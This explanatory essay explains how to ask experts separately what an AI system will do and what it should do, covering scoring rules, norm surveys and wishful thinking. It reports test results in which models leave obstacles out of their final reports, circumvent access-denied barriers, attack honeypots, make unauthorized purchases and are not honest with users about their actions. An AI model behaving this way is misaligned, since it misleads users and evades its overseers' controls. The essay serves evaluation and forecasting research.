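# Asking experts what an AI system will do separately from what it should do

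## What an AI system will do and what it should do

Forecasting an AI system's behaviour means stating in advance how likely the system is to act in a given way, in terms that can be checked later. Developers do this before releasing a model when they estimate how often it will mislead a user or exceed its permissions. Outside researchers and auditors make such forecasts too. Most people who know enough to forecast well also have views about how the system should behave, and many of them work for the company that built it. Those views can influence the forecast through the wording of the question, what the forecaster comes to believe or finds worthwhile to report, and the forecaster's power to change the outcome.

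A forecast is a probability or rate, stated in advance, for a behaviour that people can later observe. A normative judgement is a judgement of how the system should behave, regardless of what it will do. People often confuse the two in ordinary talk about AI models, although they are easy to tell apart when defined side by side.

### The missing file

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code, and that writes the user a short report when it finishes. Suppose a user asks one to compute yearly sales from four quarterly files, but the third file is missing. The agent adds up the other three. Its report may mention the missing file, or it may give only a total, in which case the user unknowingly passes on a wrong figure.

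OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests both models more often failed to mention obstacles of this kind than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, and that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the release, that the new models did about as well as the old one on most other tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend).

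An earlier test is similar to the missing-file case. OpenAI gave its models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, reports that at the highest reasoning effort the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. All these results are measurements of finished models. No human forecasters took part, so there were no forecasters' preferences to measure, and the results provide outcomes to predict without showing how well people would have predicted them.

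### Four questions about one omission

People can ask at least four questions about the agent and the file. One is about the specification, the developer's written account of the behaviour it intends. OpenAI's main specification is called the Model Spec.

| Question | A possible answer | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the agent leave the obstacle out? | In 20% of runs | Count, over runs chosen in advance |
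| Should the agent mention it? | Yes, if the gap could change the user's result | Argue about honesty, usefulness and clutter |
| What did the developer write in the specification? | "Report anything that blocked the task" | Read the document |
| What does the forecaster hope? | That omissions are rare | Ask, before any results are in |

The answers can vary independently. Without contradicting herself, an engineer can expect omissions in 20% of runs, think the right number is zero, work from a specification that doesn't cover them, and hope for 2% because she trained the model. The normative judgement is also less obvious than it looks. If the agent finds an identical copy of the file one folder up, a note about it may only be clutter, so two people who both expect 20% can disagree about how many of those omissions are wrong. Others may agree that every omission is wrong but make forecasts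 that differ tenfold.

The question of how often a model will do something also needs more detail than people usually give it, because the rate depends on the set-up as well as the model. In simulated office work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when the company added written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. The choice of tasks matters as much. For a test of misleading final reports in coding, OpenAI picked tasks likely to bring out dishonesty, and it warned that the rates would not match those in real use. A forecast of "20%" can be checked only if it names the tasks and the instructions.

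An engineer who has just read the test results may say "the model tells users about obstacles" as a forecast of what the model will nearly always do. A colleague may say it as a normative judgement, the way an adult says "we don't hit people" to a child who has just hit someone. In a specification, the sentence states an intention, and before a launch it may express little more than a hope. English uses the plain present tense for all four, so a listener who wanted a forecast may accept one of the others instead.

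Careful technical writing has the same problem. In one test, OpenAI planted honeypots, tempting targets outside the assigned task, among very hard hacking exercises to find out whether a model would cheat. Its staff wrote that a "well-aligned model is expected to avoid attacking these honeypot locations". That is clear enough as a demand, but it would have been a poor prediction about GPT-5.6 Sol, which mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of the hardest cases, with the usual production safeguards switched off. The sentence avoids being false only because the qualifier "well-aligned" makes it a definition.

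### What people do and what people approve of

Social psychologists draw a closely related distinction. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, or what most people do, from injunctive norms, or what most people approve or disapprove of. The two often agree, but they can differ. *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (Cialdini, 2003) describes an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest, where visitors were stealing fossil wood. Visitors took nearly 8% of the pieces that researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, and under 2% when the sign asked them not to take any. The first sign was meant as a reproach, but visitors seem to have read it as a description of what people usually do.

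With coding agents, people probably more often make the opposite mistake of inferring what an agent will do from what it should do. Everyone disapproves so strongly of an agent that hides a missing file that they can easily assume the behaviour is rare. An injunctive norm is itself a fact about people. A survey can establish that 90% of programmers want to hear about missing files, and a researcher can report this without making a normative judgement about whether they are right.

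Researchers disagreed about this step in 2021. Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang, Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, presented a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Visitors to a website could type in a situation and get back a short verdict such as "it's rude". The team held that Delphi described the judgements of the people behind its data and should not serve as a source of moral advice. Zeerak Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that a system which gives verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers call it, and that averaging crowdworkers' opinions does not produce ethics. Both sides had a point. "It's rude" can be tested as a forecast of what human raters would say, and Delphi did well on that test, since human judges found about 92% of its answers acceptable.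 But the website's visitors saw only the verdict, and such a score can't show whether the act is in fact rude.

### Predicting from the design

People who are asked what a system will do and answer with what it is for are using a reasonable method of prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), called this method the design stance. Someone using it assumes that a thing has a certain design and will work as designed. For example, hardly anyone knows the circuitry of their alarm clock, but people who set it for seven correctly expect it to ring at seven.

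Predicting what a product will do from what it should do works because makers test their products, fix the ones that fail and withdraw the ones they can't fix. Something similar is true of AI models. OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec through a large and varied set of worked examples, so anyone who has read it knows a good deal about how they behave. In one test, a second model acting as a safety reviewer blocked a command as unsafe, and OpenAI observed whether the agent would retry something similar or find a workaround. GPT-6 Astra did neither in any run, so a forecast based only on OpenAI's intentions would have been right every time.

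The next test in the same card had a different result. The agent ran into a barrier, such as a message denying access, and the intended behaviour was always to respect it. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. A forecaster relying on the intended behaviour would have predicted 0% for both models and missed the difference between them. Identifying how a new model differs from its predecessor is a large part of the purpose of a forecast before release.

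The failure extends beyond one test, because people rarely commission forecasts of behaviour already known to be reliable. They want them for new models, unusual conditions and situations where two aims compete. The missing file is an example of the last, where the agent should finish the job but should also be candid if it couldn't. OpenAI traced misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to complete the task and to a loose reading of what the user had allowed. Dennett said that the design stance covers only designed behaviour, so predicting what an alarm clock does when someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics.

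A language model is also designed in a weaker sense than a clock is. No engineer wrote the part that reports missing files. Training strengthens whatever a grader (a person or another model that labels outputs) marks as good, and a grader may well not notice what a tidy final report leaves out. So the trained behaviour can differ from what the developer described. It also need not improve steadily from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at disclosing a broken search tool, but GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning obstacles.

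The design-stance mistake differs from desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. A forecaster with no feelings about OpenAI could still make the design-stance mistake.

### Keeping score

One way to keep the two answers separate is to score the forecast only against what happens. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

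Suppose a forecaster believes that the agent will omit the missing file with probability 0.2. If she reports 0.2, she expects a penalty of

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

If she shades the number down to 0.1, because 0.1 sounds more like a well-behaved product, she expects

0.2 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.162 + 0.008 = 0.17.

For a belief p and a report r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report does not affect the first term, and the second is smallest when r equals p. This makes the penalty a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cares only about her expected score does best by reporting her true belief. Plausible alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, a forecaster with a belief of 0.2 would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for reporting it truthfully and only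 0.2 for reporting zero, so the rule would push her towards saying that the agent never hides anything.

The incentive to report honestly is small. Lowering her forecast from 0.2 to 0.1 worsens her expected score by 0.01, and a forecaster with a stake in the release may gain far more than that from giving a reassuring number.

Taking the design stance, and so forecasting from intentions, also worsens the score a great deal when a model falls short of what was intended, but only slightly when it is nearly as good as intended. On GPT-5.6 Sol, someone who reported a zero chance of circumvention for each run of the access-denied test would have averaged 0.64, while someone who reported 0.64 would have averaged 0.23. On GPT-6 Astra, a report of zero would have averaged 0.19, and a report of 0.19 would have averaged 0.15.

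Another measure is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If she is calibrated, events she gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated forecast may not be very informative. Suppose an omission occurs in 20 of 100 runs, all of them among the 40 longest tasks. A forecaster who says 0.2 every time is calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16. One who says 0.5 for the 40 longest tasks and zero for the rest is also calibrated, but has a better score of 0.10.

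A normative judgement can't have a Brier score, because counting runs can't show that the agent ought to have mentioned the file. A forecaster who lowers her probability because of what she thinks the agent ought to do will score worse when the results come in.

### Who needs both answers

People deciding whether to release a model need to know how often it is likely to misbehave and how often they would accept, and a statement such as "The model is honest about its work" gives neither. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse on deception and on asking for authorization, and that it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Less than two months later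 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, knowing that it failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The two decisions may be consistent, but to check, one would need to know the rates OpenAI expected in use and the rates it would accept.

Commentators also mix predictions with judgments about what is acceptable. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, while Mowshowitz thought Astra was "pretty misaligned" and took the similar scores of its successors as a sign of losing ground. Both descriptions of Astra could be true, since a model can be better than the last one and still not good enough. The remark about losing ground includes a forecast that, as models advance, tests will become more misleading and the challenges harder. Evidence could bear on that forecast, but how well aligned a model needs to be is a separate question.

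People who write specifications can use the gap between what a system will do and what it should do to find what needs fixing. If an agent fails to mention the missing file in 20% of runs, training may have failed to teach the rule, or the rule may not have made clear which obstacles count. Writers who assume the system follows the specification won't look for a gap, and those who treat its current behaviour as the standard may close the gap by loosening the rule. In its access-denied test, OpenAI reported the observed rates alongside the intended behaviour, which guards against both mistakes.

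Outside auditors have to work out which kind of claim they are checking. OpenAI wrote in the same card that when GPT-6 Astra recognizes signs that a teenager may need support, "it is designed to reinforce healthy boundaries". Training records could confirm that the model was designed to do this, but not how often it does. To measure how often, an auditor needs the tasks, the set-up, the grader and enough runs. Even a result with no failures has limits, as OpenAI cautioned about the honeypot test, in which GPT-6 Astra made no attacks. If an agent hid a missing file in 1% of runs, an auditor would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs in a row.

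## Wording the forecast question and the norm question

A forecast question needs resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true, before anyone makes a forecast. The criteria should let a count settle the question. Most people would ask whether the coding agent will tell the user about the missing sales file, but nobody could score the answers. One engineer who says "80%" may mean that the agent mentions the file in four runs out of five, while another may mean that she is 80% sure it nearly always does. The two may also have different models in mind.

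### A question that a count can settle

A forecast question should first specify the model version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models facing very hard or impossible tasks would go beyond the targets they had permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, so a forecast about "OpenAI's model" could have been nearly right for one and badly wrong for the other. The question also has to state test conditions, such as the absence of OpenAI's production safeguards in this test. It should also quote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, because added instructions can lower the rate, as they did in Codex.

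The question should name the list of tasks and say how they are drawn from it, because a tester who picks tasks after watching the model struggle will find a higher rate than one who draws them at random. For the missing file, it should also say that the agent can't reach another copy.

The number of runs matters because the measured rate varies by chance. A model with a long-run omission rate of 15% has about a 35% chance of omitting the file in at least 20% of runs in a 20-run test, but only about a 3% chance in a 200-run test. Adding tasks helps more than repeating them, since a model that omits the file once will probably do so again on the same task. With five runs on each of 40 tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 200 runs estimate the rate about as precisely as 67 runs on separate tasks would.

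A grader then decides whether each final message leaves out the obstacle. Suppose the agent omits it in 20% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of the omissions but wrongly flags 5% of the messages that mention it. The recorded rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, close to the true rate. If the true rate were 2%, the same grader would record 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Forecasters are predicting the recorded rate, so they need to know who the grader is and how often it makes mistakes. If the grader is a model, its version and instructions must stay fixed. OpenAI also kept them fixed in a study that forecast behaviour by simulating a release.

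A question about a threshold is easy to confuse with a question about the rate. A forecaster who expects omissions in 20% of runs should give a probability of 0.2 to "the next run will omit the file" and about 0.53 to "at least 40 of 200 runs will omit the file". A threshold is useful if somebody would act on it, such as the omission rate at which the company would delay the release. The question also needs a closing date for forecasts, before anyone sees results, and a deadline for the testers to finish.

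| Wording | Readings it permits |
|---|---|
| "Will it tell the user?" | Some model, under some instructions, mentions the problem once, usually or always, in its final message or only in a log |
| "Will release candidate 3 report missing files appropriately?" | The model is fixed, but each reader decides which files deserve a mention and in what words |
| "Will at least 40 of 200 final messages from release candidate 3 fail to say that a file was missing, in runs finished by 31 January 2027 under the attached prompt, task list and labelling rule?" | The count is 40 or more, or it isn't |

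### Why "appropriately" spoils a forecast

A forecaster asked whether an agent will act "appropriately" has to predict what it will do, judge that behavior, and report both as one number. If q is the probability of an omission and v is the share of omissions that the forecaster considers wrong, her forecast of inappropriate omissions is q × v. Two people who both expect omissions in 20% of runs will answer 20% and 10% if one thinks every omission is wrong and the other thinks half of them are harmless. Anyone comparing their answers would think they disagreed about what the agent will do.

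"Misaligned" has the same defect, and people dispute the word even when they accept the counts. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed several of OpenAI's test results but called it "bullshit" to draw qualitative claims about alignment from tests of mundane use. If a question had asked whether Astra would "prove aligned", OpenAI and this critic would still have disagreed about the answer after the results came in.

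A fixed labelling rule still involves judgement, because somebody has to decide that "based on the available data" is too vague to count as telling the user. But the rule's writer decides this once, before the forecasts, and a forecaster who thinks the decision is silly can still predict how many messages will fail under the rule. If the company cares only about omissions that matter, the writer can define those in countable terms, for example by including only cases in which the missing file would change the total by more than 1%.

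The verbs also need care. "Hide the missing file" implies a motive, while "fail to mention it" describes the message. *The power of moral words* (2019) reported that morally loaded language changed how people behaved in a game about dividing money. That finding doesn't show whether loaded verbs also shift the probabilities experts give, but neutral verbs have no downside.

### Asking for an opinion or for a shared norm

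The norm question needs no test runs, but it is easy to word badly. If the question is "How appropriate is it for the agent to leave the missing file out?", some respondents will give their own opinion and others will say what they think most people believe. These can differ considerably. In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure* (2025), Plaß had 438 people in Britain divide £2.50 with a stranger and asked how appropriate it was to give the stranger 40% or 50%. About 59% personally rated this "very appropriate", but only 39% thought that this would be the most common answer.

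A direct rating question, worded "in your own opinion", measures the respondent's normative judgement. The experimenter can't pay respondents for accuracy, because there is nothing external to check their answers against. To measure the shared norm, economists mostly use a different method. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced it. Respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter later picks one action at random and pays a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common one.

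Suppose an engineer thinks leaving out the missing file is fairly harmless but expects most other respondents to tick "very inappropriate". She earns the bonus by ticking "very inappropriate" too. Her answer therefore records what she believes about the group rather than her own preference, as Krupka and Weber intended.

A weakness of the method is that it pays people for matching each other's answers, whatever those answers are. If everyone expected everyone else to tick the top box, ticking it would earn the bonus, even if the question were about theft. The method relies on the norm being the most obvious answer to agree on, and Krupka and Weber left out a neutral midpoint because it would have been another obvious answer. In a reassuring later test, *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) planted the phrase "very socially appropriate" in a story about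 a doctor who ignores a beggar. People who could earn a bonus rated the doctor almost exactly as people who couldn't, so the bonus did not push them towards the planted phrase.

Krupka and Weber tried the method on the Dictator Game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum with another who has no say. Their 199 respondents, recruited through three American universities, read one of two versions. In one, the dictator starts with $10 and may give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. A final split of $6 for the dictator and $4 for the other player scored 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the dictator gave $4, and −0.09 when he took $1. Because the scores differed even though the split was the same, a norm question has to describe the action as well as the result. An agent that writes "Total: $4.1m" and one that writes "Total for all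 four quarters: $4.1m" leave the user with the same wrong figure, but people may judge them differently.

The Krupka-Weber game is harder to understand than a direct question. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 751 Americans. Almost half of those playing the game got a question about their task wrong at the first attempt, against fewer than one in ten of those who gave direct ratings. Taking was less acceptable than giving under every method, but the gap was largest in the direct ratings and smallest in the game. The direct ratings also best fitted the choices of Krupka and Weber's student players, though only slightly. Huffman and colleagues warned that this might not hold for contested norms, where people may give the answer that looks good.

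The case for paying respondents to match others' answers is strongest when they have a stake. In one of the experiments by Fallucchi and colleagues, 2,512 people in Britain typed strings of characters and then learned whether they had beaten another participant. They rated how appropriate others would find it to award a £0.50 bonus to the better performer. Without pay for matching, those who would lose under this rule gave it an average of 0.63, and those who would gain gave it 0.71. With £1 for a match, both groups gave it 0.67. The researchers assigned winners and losers largely at random, so the stake probably caused the gap. People who work for an AI developer also have something to lose if everyone agrees that their agent's omissions are unacceptable, but these experiments didn't specifically recruit such people.

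Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, also found that dictators, recipients and bystanders reported the same norms in the Krupka-Weber game. So it seems safe to let insiders play it, as long as the form names the group whose ratings they must match. Krupka and Weber mention an application of the game in a firm where financial advisers and their supervisors held different norms about how to treat clients. A developer's staff and its users may also hold different norms about missing files.

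### Norms for language models that divide money

Two experiments have applied the game to language models. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports the first, which had 1,153 participants in Britain. Each rated all eleven whole-pound splits of £10 in the Dictator Game. For 576 of them the dictator was a person, and for the other 577 it was a language model to which a person had delegated the choice. Participants could earn £0.50 by matching the most common rating in their condition.

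Both groups rated the equal split highest. But in eight of the eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving £7, participants rated the model's choice as less appropriate than the same choice by a person. The gap was widest when the recipient got £4, at 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1. It was larger on average for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower when a model chose it, so participants seem to disapprove partly of the delegation itself.

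The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the player receiving an offer can reject it and leave both players with nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans to rate how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. They compared three versions of the game, in which two people played each other, a model made an offer to a person, or a person made an offer to a model. Participants objected no more to a model rejecting an offer than to a person rejecting one. When a model rather than a person made the offer, they rated rejecting generous offers (those above half) as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate. They rated rejecting stingy offers about the same whoever made them. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this to mean that people don't want a model to be too generous with its principal's money.

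No participant in either experiment predicted what a model would do, and no model divided any money. Participants also reported their trust in AI, but not what they hoped a model would choose. The title refers to what people "expect", which can mean what they predict or what they demand, but the ratings cover only what they demand. Niszczota and Antoniou state that they studied norms, not behaviour, and contrast their results with an earlier experiment on actual play. In that experiment, people were more likely to reject a low offer from an AI than from a person, and less likely to reject a high one. The earlier experiment also differed in using repeated rounds, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain.

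Getting from a norm to a forecast takes a further estimate. Krupka and Weber's model of a human dictator values an action a at

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money the dictator keeps, V is what that money is worth to him, N(a) is the appropriateness rating and γ is the weight he gives to it. They estimated the weight from people's choices and found that players would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately. Someone who wanted to predict a coding agent from a norm survey would need the agent's own γ, or something that does the same job, and would have to get it by watching the agent.

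### Order, respondents and room for an opinion

Direct evidence suggests that the order of norm questions and other tasks has little effect. D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo, in *Norm elicitation in within-subject designs* (2016), had the same people rate norms and play a bribery game, and found that it mattered little which came first. Plaß likewise found no significant difference in sharing when the norm questions came before the decision. But another of her comparisons suggests that what the norm questions cover may affect the forecasts that follow. Everyone answered norm questions and then said whether they expected others to share fairly. The share who said yes was 63% when the norm questions covered only fair sharing and 74% when they also covered stingy sharing.

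That result is small and significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. It is also the closest thing here to a norm question moving a forecast, and the forecast moved towards good behaviour. Most of Plaß's dictators did share fairly, so the shift led more people to the right answer. With a model that often falls short of what people want, the same shift would lead fewer people to the right answer. Asking for the forecast first avoids this risk. Researchers with many respondents could randomize the order and measure the effect, but they would need about 280 people for each order to detect a shift as large as Plaß's with 80% power, and few developers could find that many informed forecasters.

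Forecasters may also use the number to express an opinion the form didn't ask for. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes experiments on this habit by the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker, who call it response substitution. In one, people judged the quality of a snack bar from pictures, and those who couldn't add comments let their opinion of the company's morals affect their ratings. In another, people who had imagined excellent food and service at a restaurant rated its décor less generously if they knew they could comment later. By analogy, an engineer who is angry about omissions may forecast 40% as a protest, and one who is proud of the model may forecast 2%.

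Putting a box for the forecaster's hopes before the forecast would give her somewhere else to express them, but it might also fix the number she hopes for in her mind just before she has to give the number she expects. In the restaurant experiment, promising space later was enough, so it is safer to announce the box at the top of the form and put it after the forecast. Gal and Rucker studied ratings of consumer goods, so applying their remedy to probabilities is an inference from their results.

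It also matters whether the same people answer both questions. Krupka and Weber took their ratings from one group and their choices from another, so neither task could influence the other. Asking the same people both questions gives up that protection, but it is the only way to see whether those who hope for few omissions also predict few. Some expert panels collect paired ratings of likelihood and desirability for this reason.

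The case for asking forecasters for a full distribution also rests on reasoning alone. Suppose two forecasters both expect an average omission rate of 20%. One is nearly sure that the rate is close to 20%, while the other thinks it equally likely that training has cut the rate to 2% or left it at 38%. If the company would delay the release at 30%, the first sees almost no chance of a delay and the second sees an even chance. Forecasters can show this difference by dividing 100 points among ranges for the number of omissions. The Brier score extends to these answers and remains proper. It is the sum, across all ranges, of the squared difference between the share of points given to a range and the outcome, which is 1 for the range that occurs and 0 for the others.

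Averages can also mislead about norms. In Krupka and Weber's study, giving away all $10 had a mildly positive average rating of 0.18, but 43% of respondents rated it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate. An analyst should publish the full distribution of ratings, especially when people disagree about a behaviour.

### A paired questionnaire for the missing file

The form below suits a panel of a developer's staff and outsiders. The model, dates and sums are invented. Item 6 adapts a comprehension question from Fallucchi and colleagues, and the form repeats the correct answer before respondents continue.

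*Opening note.* You will first forecast what the agent will do. Later items cover what you think it should do and what you hope it will do, so please keep those opinions out of your forecast. The last item is for comments. You can't return to an earlier item.

*The test*

- Model: release candidate 3, as saved on 4 January 2027, with production safeguards on.
- Set-up: the system prompt in Annex A. The agent can open files and run code but can't use the internet.
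- Tasks: 200 requests for a yearly total from four quarterly sales files, drawn at random from the 1,000 in Annex B. Testers delete one file from each and leave no copy. Each request gets one run.
- Labelling rule: a run is an omission if the final message says neither that a file was missing nor that the total leaves out a quarter. Vague phrases such as "based on the available data" don't count as saying so, and neither does a note in a log. A message that asks the user for the missing file does. A run with no final message after an hour is not an omission.
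- Graders: two people label every message without seeing the forecasts, and a third settles disagreements.
- Dates: forecasts close on 11 January 2027, and testers finish the runs by 31 January.

*What will the agent do?*

1. What is the probability that 40 or more of the 200 runs will be omissions?
2. Divide 100 points among these counts according to how likely you think each range is: 0–1, 2–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–79, 80–200. The last two should add up to your answer to item 1.
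3. Which results from this model or its predecessors have you seen on tasks like these?

*What should it do?*

4. In your own opinion, how appropriate is each of these: (a) giving the total without mentioning the missing file, (b) giving the total and mentioning it, (c) giving no total and asking for the file? Use the scale "very inappropriate", "somewhat inappropriate", "somewhat appropriate", "very appropriate".
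5. What is the largest number of omissions in 200 runs at which you would still release the model?

*What do users think it should do?*

6. In item 7 you can earn £5. Which answers earn it: those that match your own opinion, the most common rating among users, the developer's specification, or what the agent usually does? (Correct: the most common rating among users.)
7. Two hundred professional users of coding agents are rating (a), (b) and (c) on the same scale, and each earns £5 for matching the group's most common rating of one action drawn at random. Rate how socially appropriate each action is. You earn £5 if your rating of the drawn action matches theirs.

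*What do you hope?*

8. How many omissions in 200 runs do you hope the testers will find?
9. Do you work for the developer, own shares in it, or stand to gain or lose in any other way from the result or the release decision?
10. What else would you like to say about the agent, the test or the release?

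## How a forecaster's hopes and fears alter what they believe

An engineer who hopes that her coding agent rarely leaves out a missing file may forecast an omission rate of 10% when the results she has seen suggest 20%. Her hope may have changed what she believes, in which case she would write 10% even in a private notebook. If she instead believed 20% but wrote 10%, she would be misreporting, which has different causes and remedies.

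In experiments, desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is less pervasive than most people assume. Wishes strongly affect which outcome people predict when they have to pick one, but they affect stated probabilities much less.

### How an honest forecaster becomes too hopeful

A forecaster's wishes can affect which evidence they look for. People testing a hypothesis tend to search for cases that fit it, and Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of the experiments, suggest that a wish may determine which hypothesis they test. An engineer testing whether an agent owns up to problems will search the logs for runs in which it did, and she will find some. A colleague who wants to delay the release can find omissions in the same logs just as easily.

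People can also require less evidence for a conclusion they want to be true. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome conclusion and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), people took a sham test for an enzyme deficiency. Those who thought the deficiency was harmful took longer to accept that the result was complete, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it was harmless.

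Repeating disappointing tests but not encouraging ones distorts the evidence, even if it looks diligent. Suppose a candid model passes a quick check 80% of the time and an evasive one passes 40% of the time, and an engineer thinks her model is equally likely to be either. She accepts a pass, but after a fail she suspects a glitch, reruns the check and uses the second result. A candid model ends up with a pass 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the time, and an evasive one 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the time. A pass should therefore raise her probability that the model is candid from 50% to 60%. If she treats it as a pass from a single check, she will raise it to 67%. Her belief will then average 58% over passes and fails, while an unbiased reader of the same results would average 50%.

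The wish may also only break a tie. If the evidence is evenly balanced and the engineer has to answer yes or no, she can give the answer she would like without changing her view of the odds. Much of the best-known evidence for desirability bias is about such ties.

### The marked cards

In the standard experiment, from 1951, the psychologist R. W. Marks showed children packs of cards and told them what share had pictures, from 10% to 90%. Before each draw, she asked whether they expected a picture. A picture won a point with some packs and lost one with others. When only 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Two years later, Irwin tried the same game on undergraduates and found a much smaller gap. Across all packs, they predicted the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost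 them.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled data from 12 groups of adults, 841 people in all, who had predicted outcomes in games of chance. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.71). For example, if 40% of people predict a card when they don't want it, about 60% predict it when they do.

The effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead. Across nine groups with 286 people, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations. For less artificial events, such as darts matches and quizzes, the average difference was a significant but small 0.20 across five groups with 409 people. If forecasters' estimates of the agent's omission rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.20 would shift them by three points.

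The participants were ordinary volunteers, many of them students. The experimenters created the preferences by attaching points, money or team membership to an outcome. This gives much stronger evidence that preferences alter beliefs than a survey could, but someone with a dollar bet on a card has far less at stake than someone who has spent years working on a model.

### Picking an outcome and stating a probability

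*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments on why people are biased when they predict what will happen but not when they judge how likely it is. In the first, 15 students each made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards. A computer told them whether a certain card would win them a dollar, lose them a dollar or do nothing. It hid this from the experimenter, who might otherwise have influenced their answers. Every correct prediction earned 25 cents. Students predicted the card 69% of the time when it would win a dollar, 50% when it was neutral and 38% when it would lose one.

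If the wish made evidence look stronger, or lowered the amount of evidence people required, it should have had the same effect on other questions. So the researchers gave 39 students trivia questions, such as whether a lion or a blue whale is louder, and attached the dollar to one of the answers. Students chose that answer 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52% when it would lose them one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect returned when another 30 students answered nearly impossible questions, such as whether Paris got its first police force in 1667 or 1676. They chose the answer with the dollar attached 48% of the time when it would win them money and 31% when it would lose them money.

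Windschitl and colleagues concluded that people are mostly realistic about evidence but guess optimistically when an answer feels arbitrary. Someone can reasonably guess that a card with a 40% chance will be drawn, because it comes up 40% of the time. But if she is asked whether a whale or a lion is louder and thinks it's the whale, she can't answer "lion" without contradicting herself.

Their other two experiments support this. In one, 46 students either pressed one of two buttons or moved a slider between the two outcomes. Those with buttons chose the card 72% of the time if it won a dollar and 38% if it lost one. With the slider, the average position was 53 out of 100 for a winning card and 48 for a losing one, a difference that was not quite significant. In the other experiment, 44 students used similar sliders to give both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" about every card. The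 money affected their hunches but not their assessments.

The wording of a question seems to matter as well as the scale. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (2023), Park, Windschitl and colleagues led people to prefer one side in a basketball game or an endurance race, then showed them most of the contest. They asked some people to predict the winner and others to say who was more likely to win. Both questions allowed only two answers and were logically equivalent, but people chose their preferred side more often when asked for a prediction. People apparently hear "who will win?" as a request for a hunch, and experts may too. Park and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which many petroleum specialists predicted that a well would succeed after putting its chances below 30%, though this mismatch alone can't show that they were hoping for oil.

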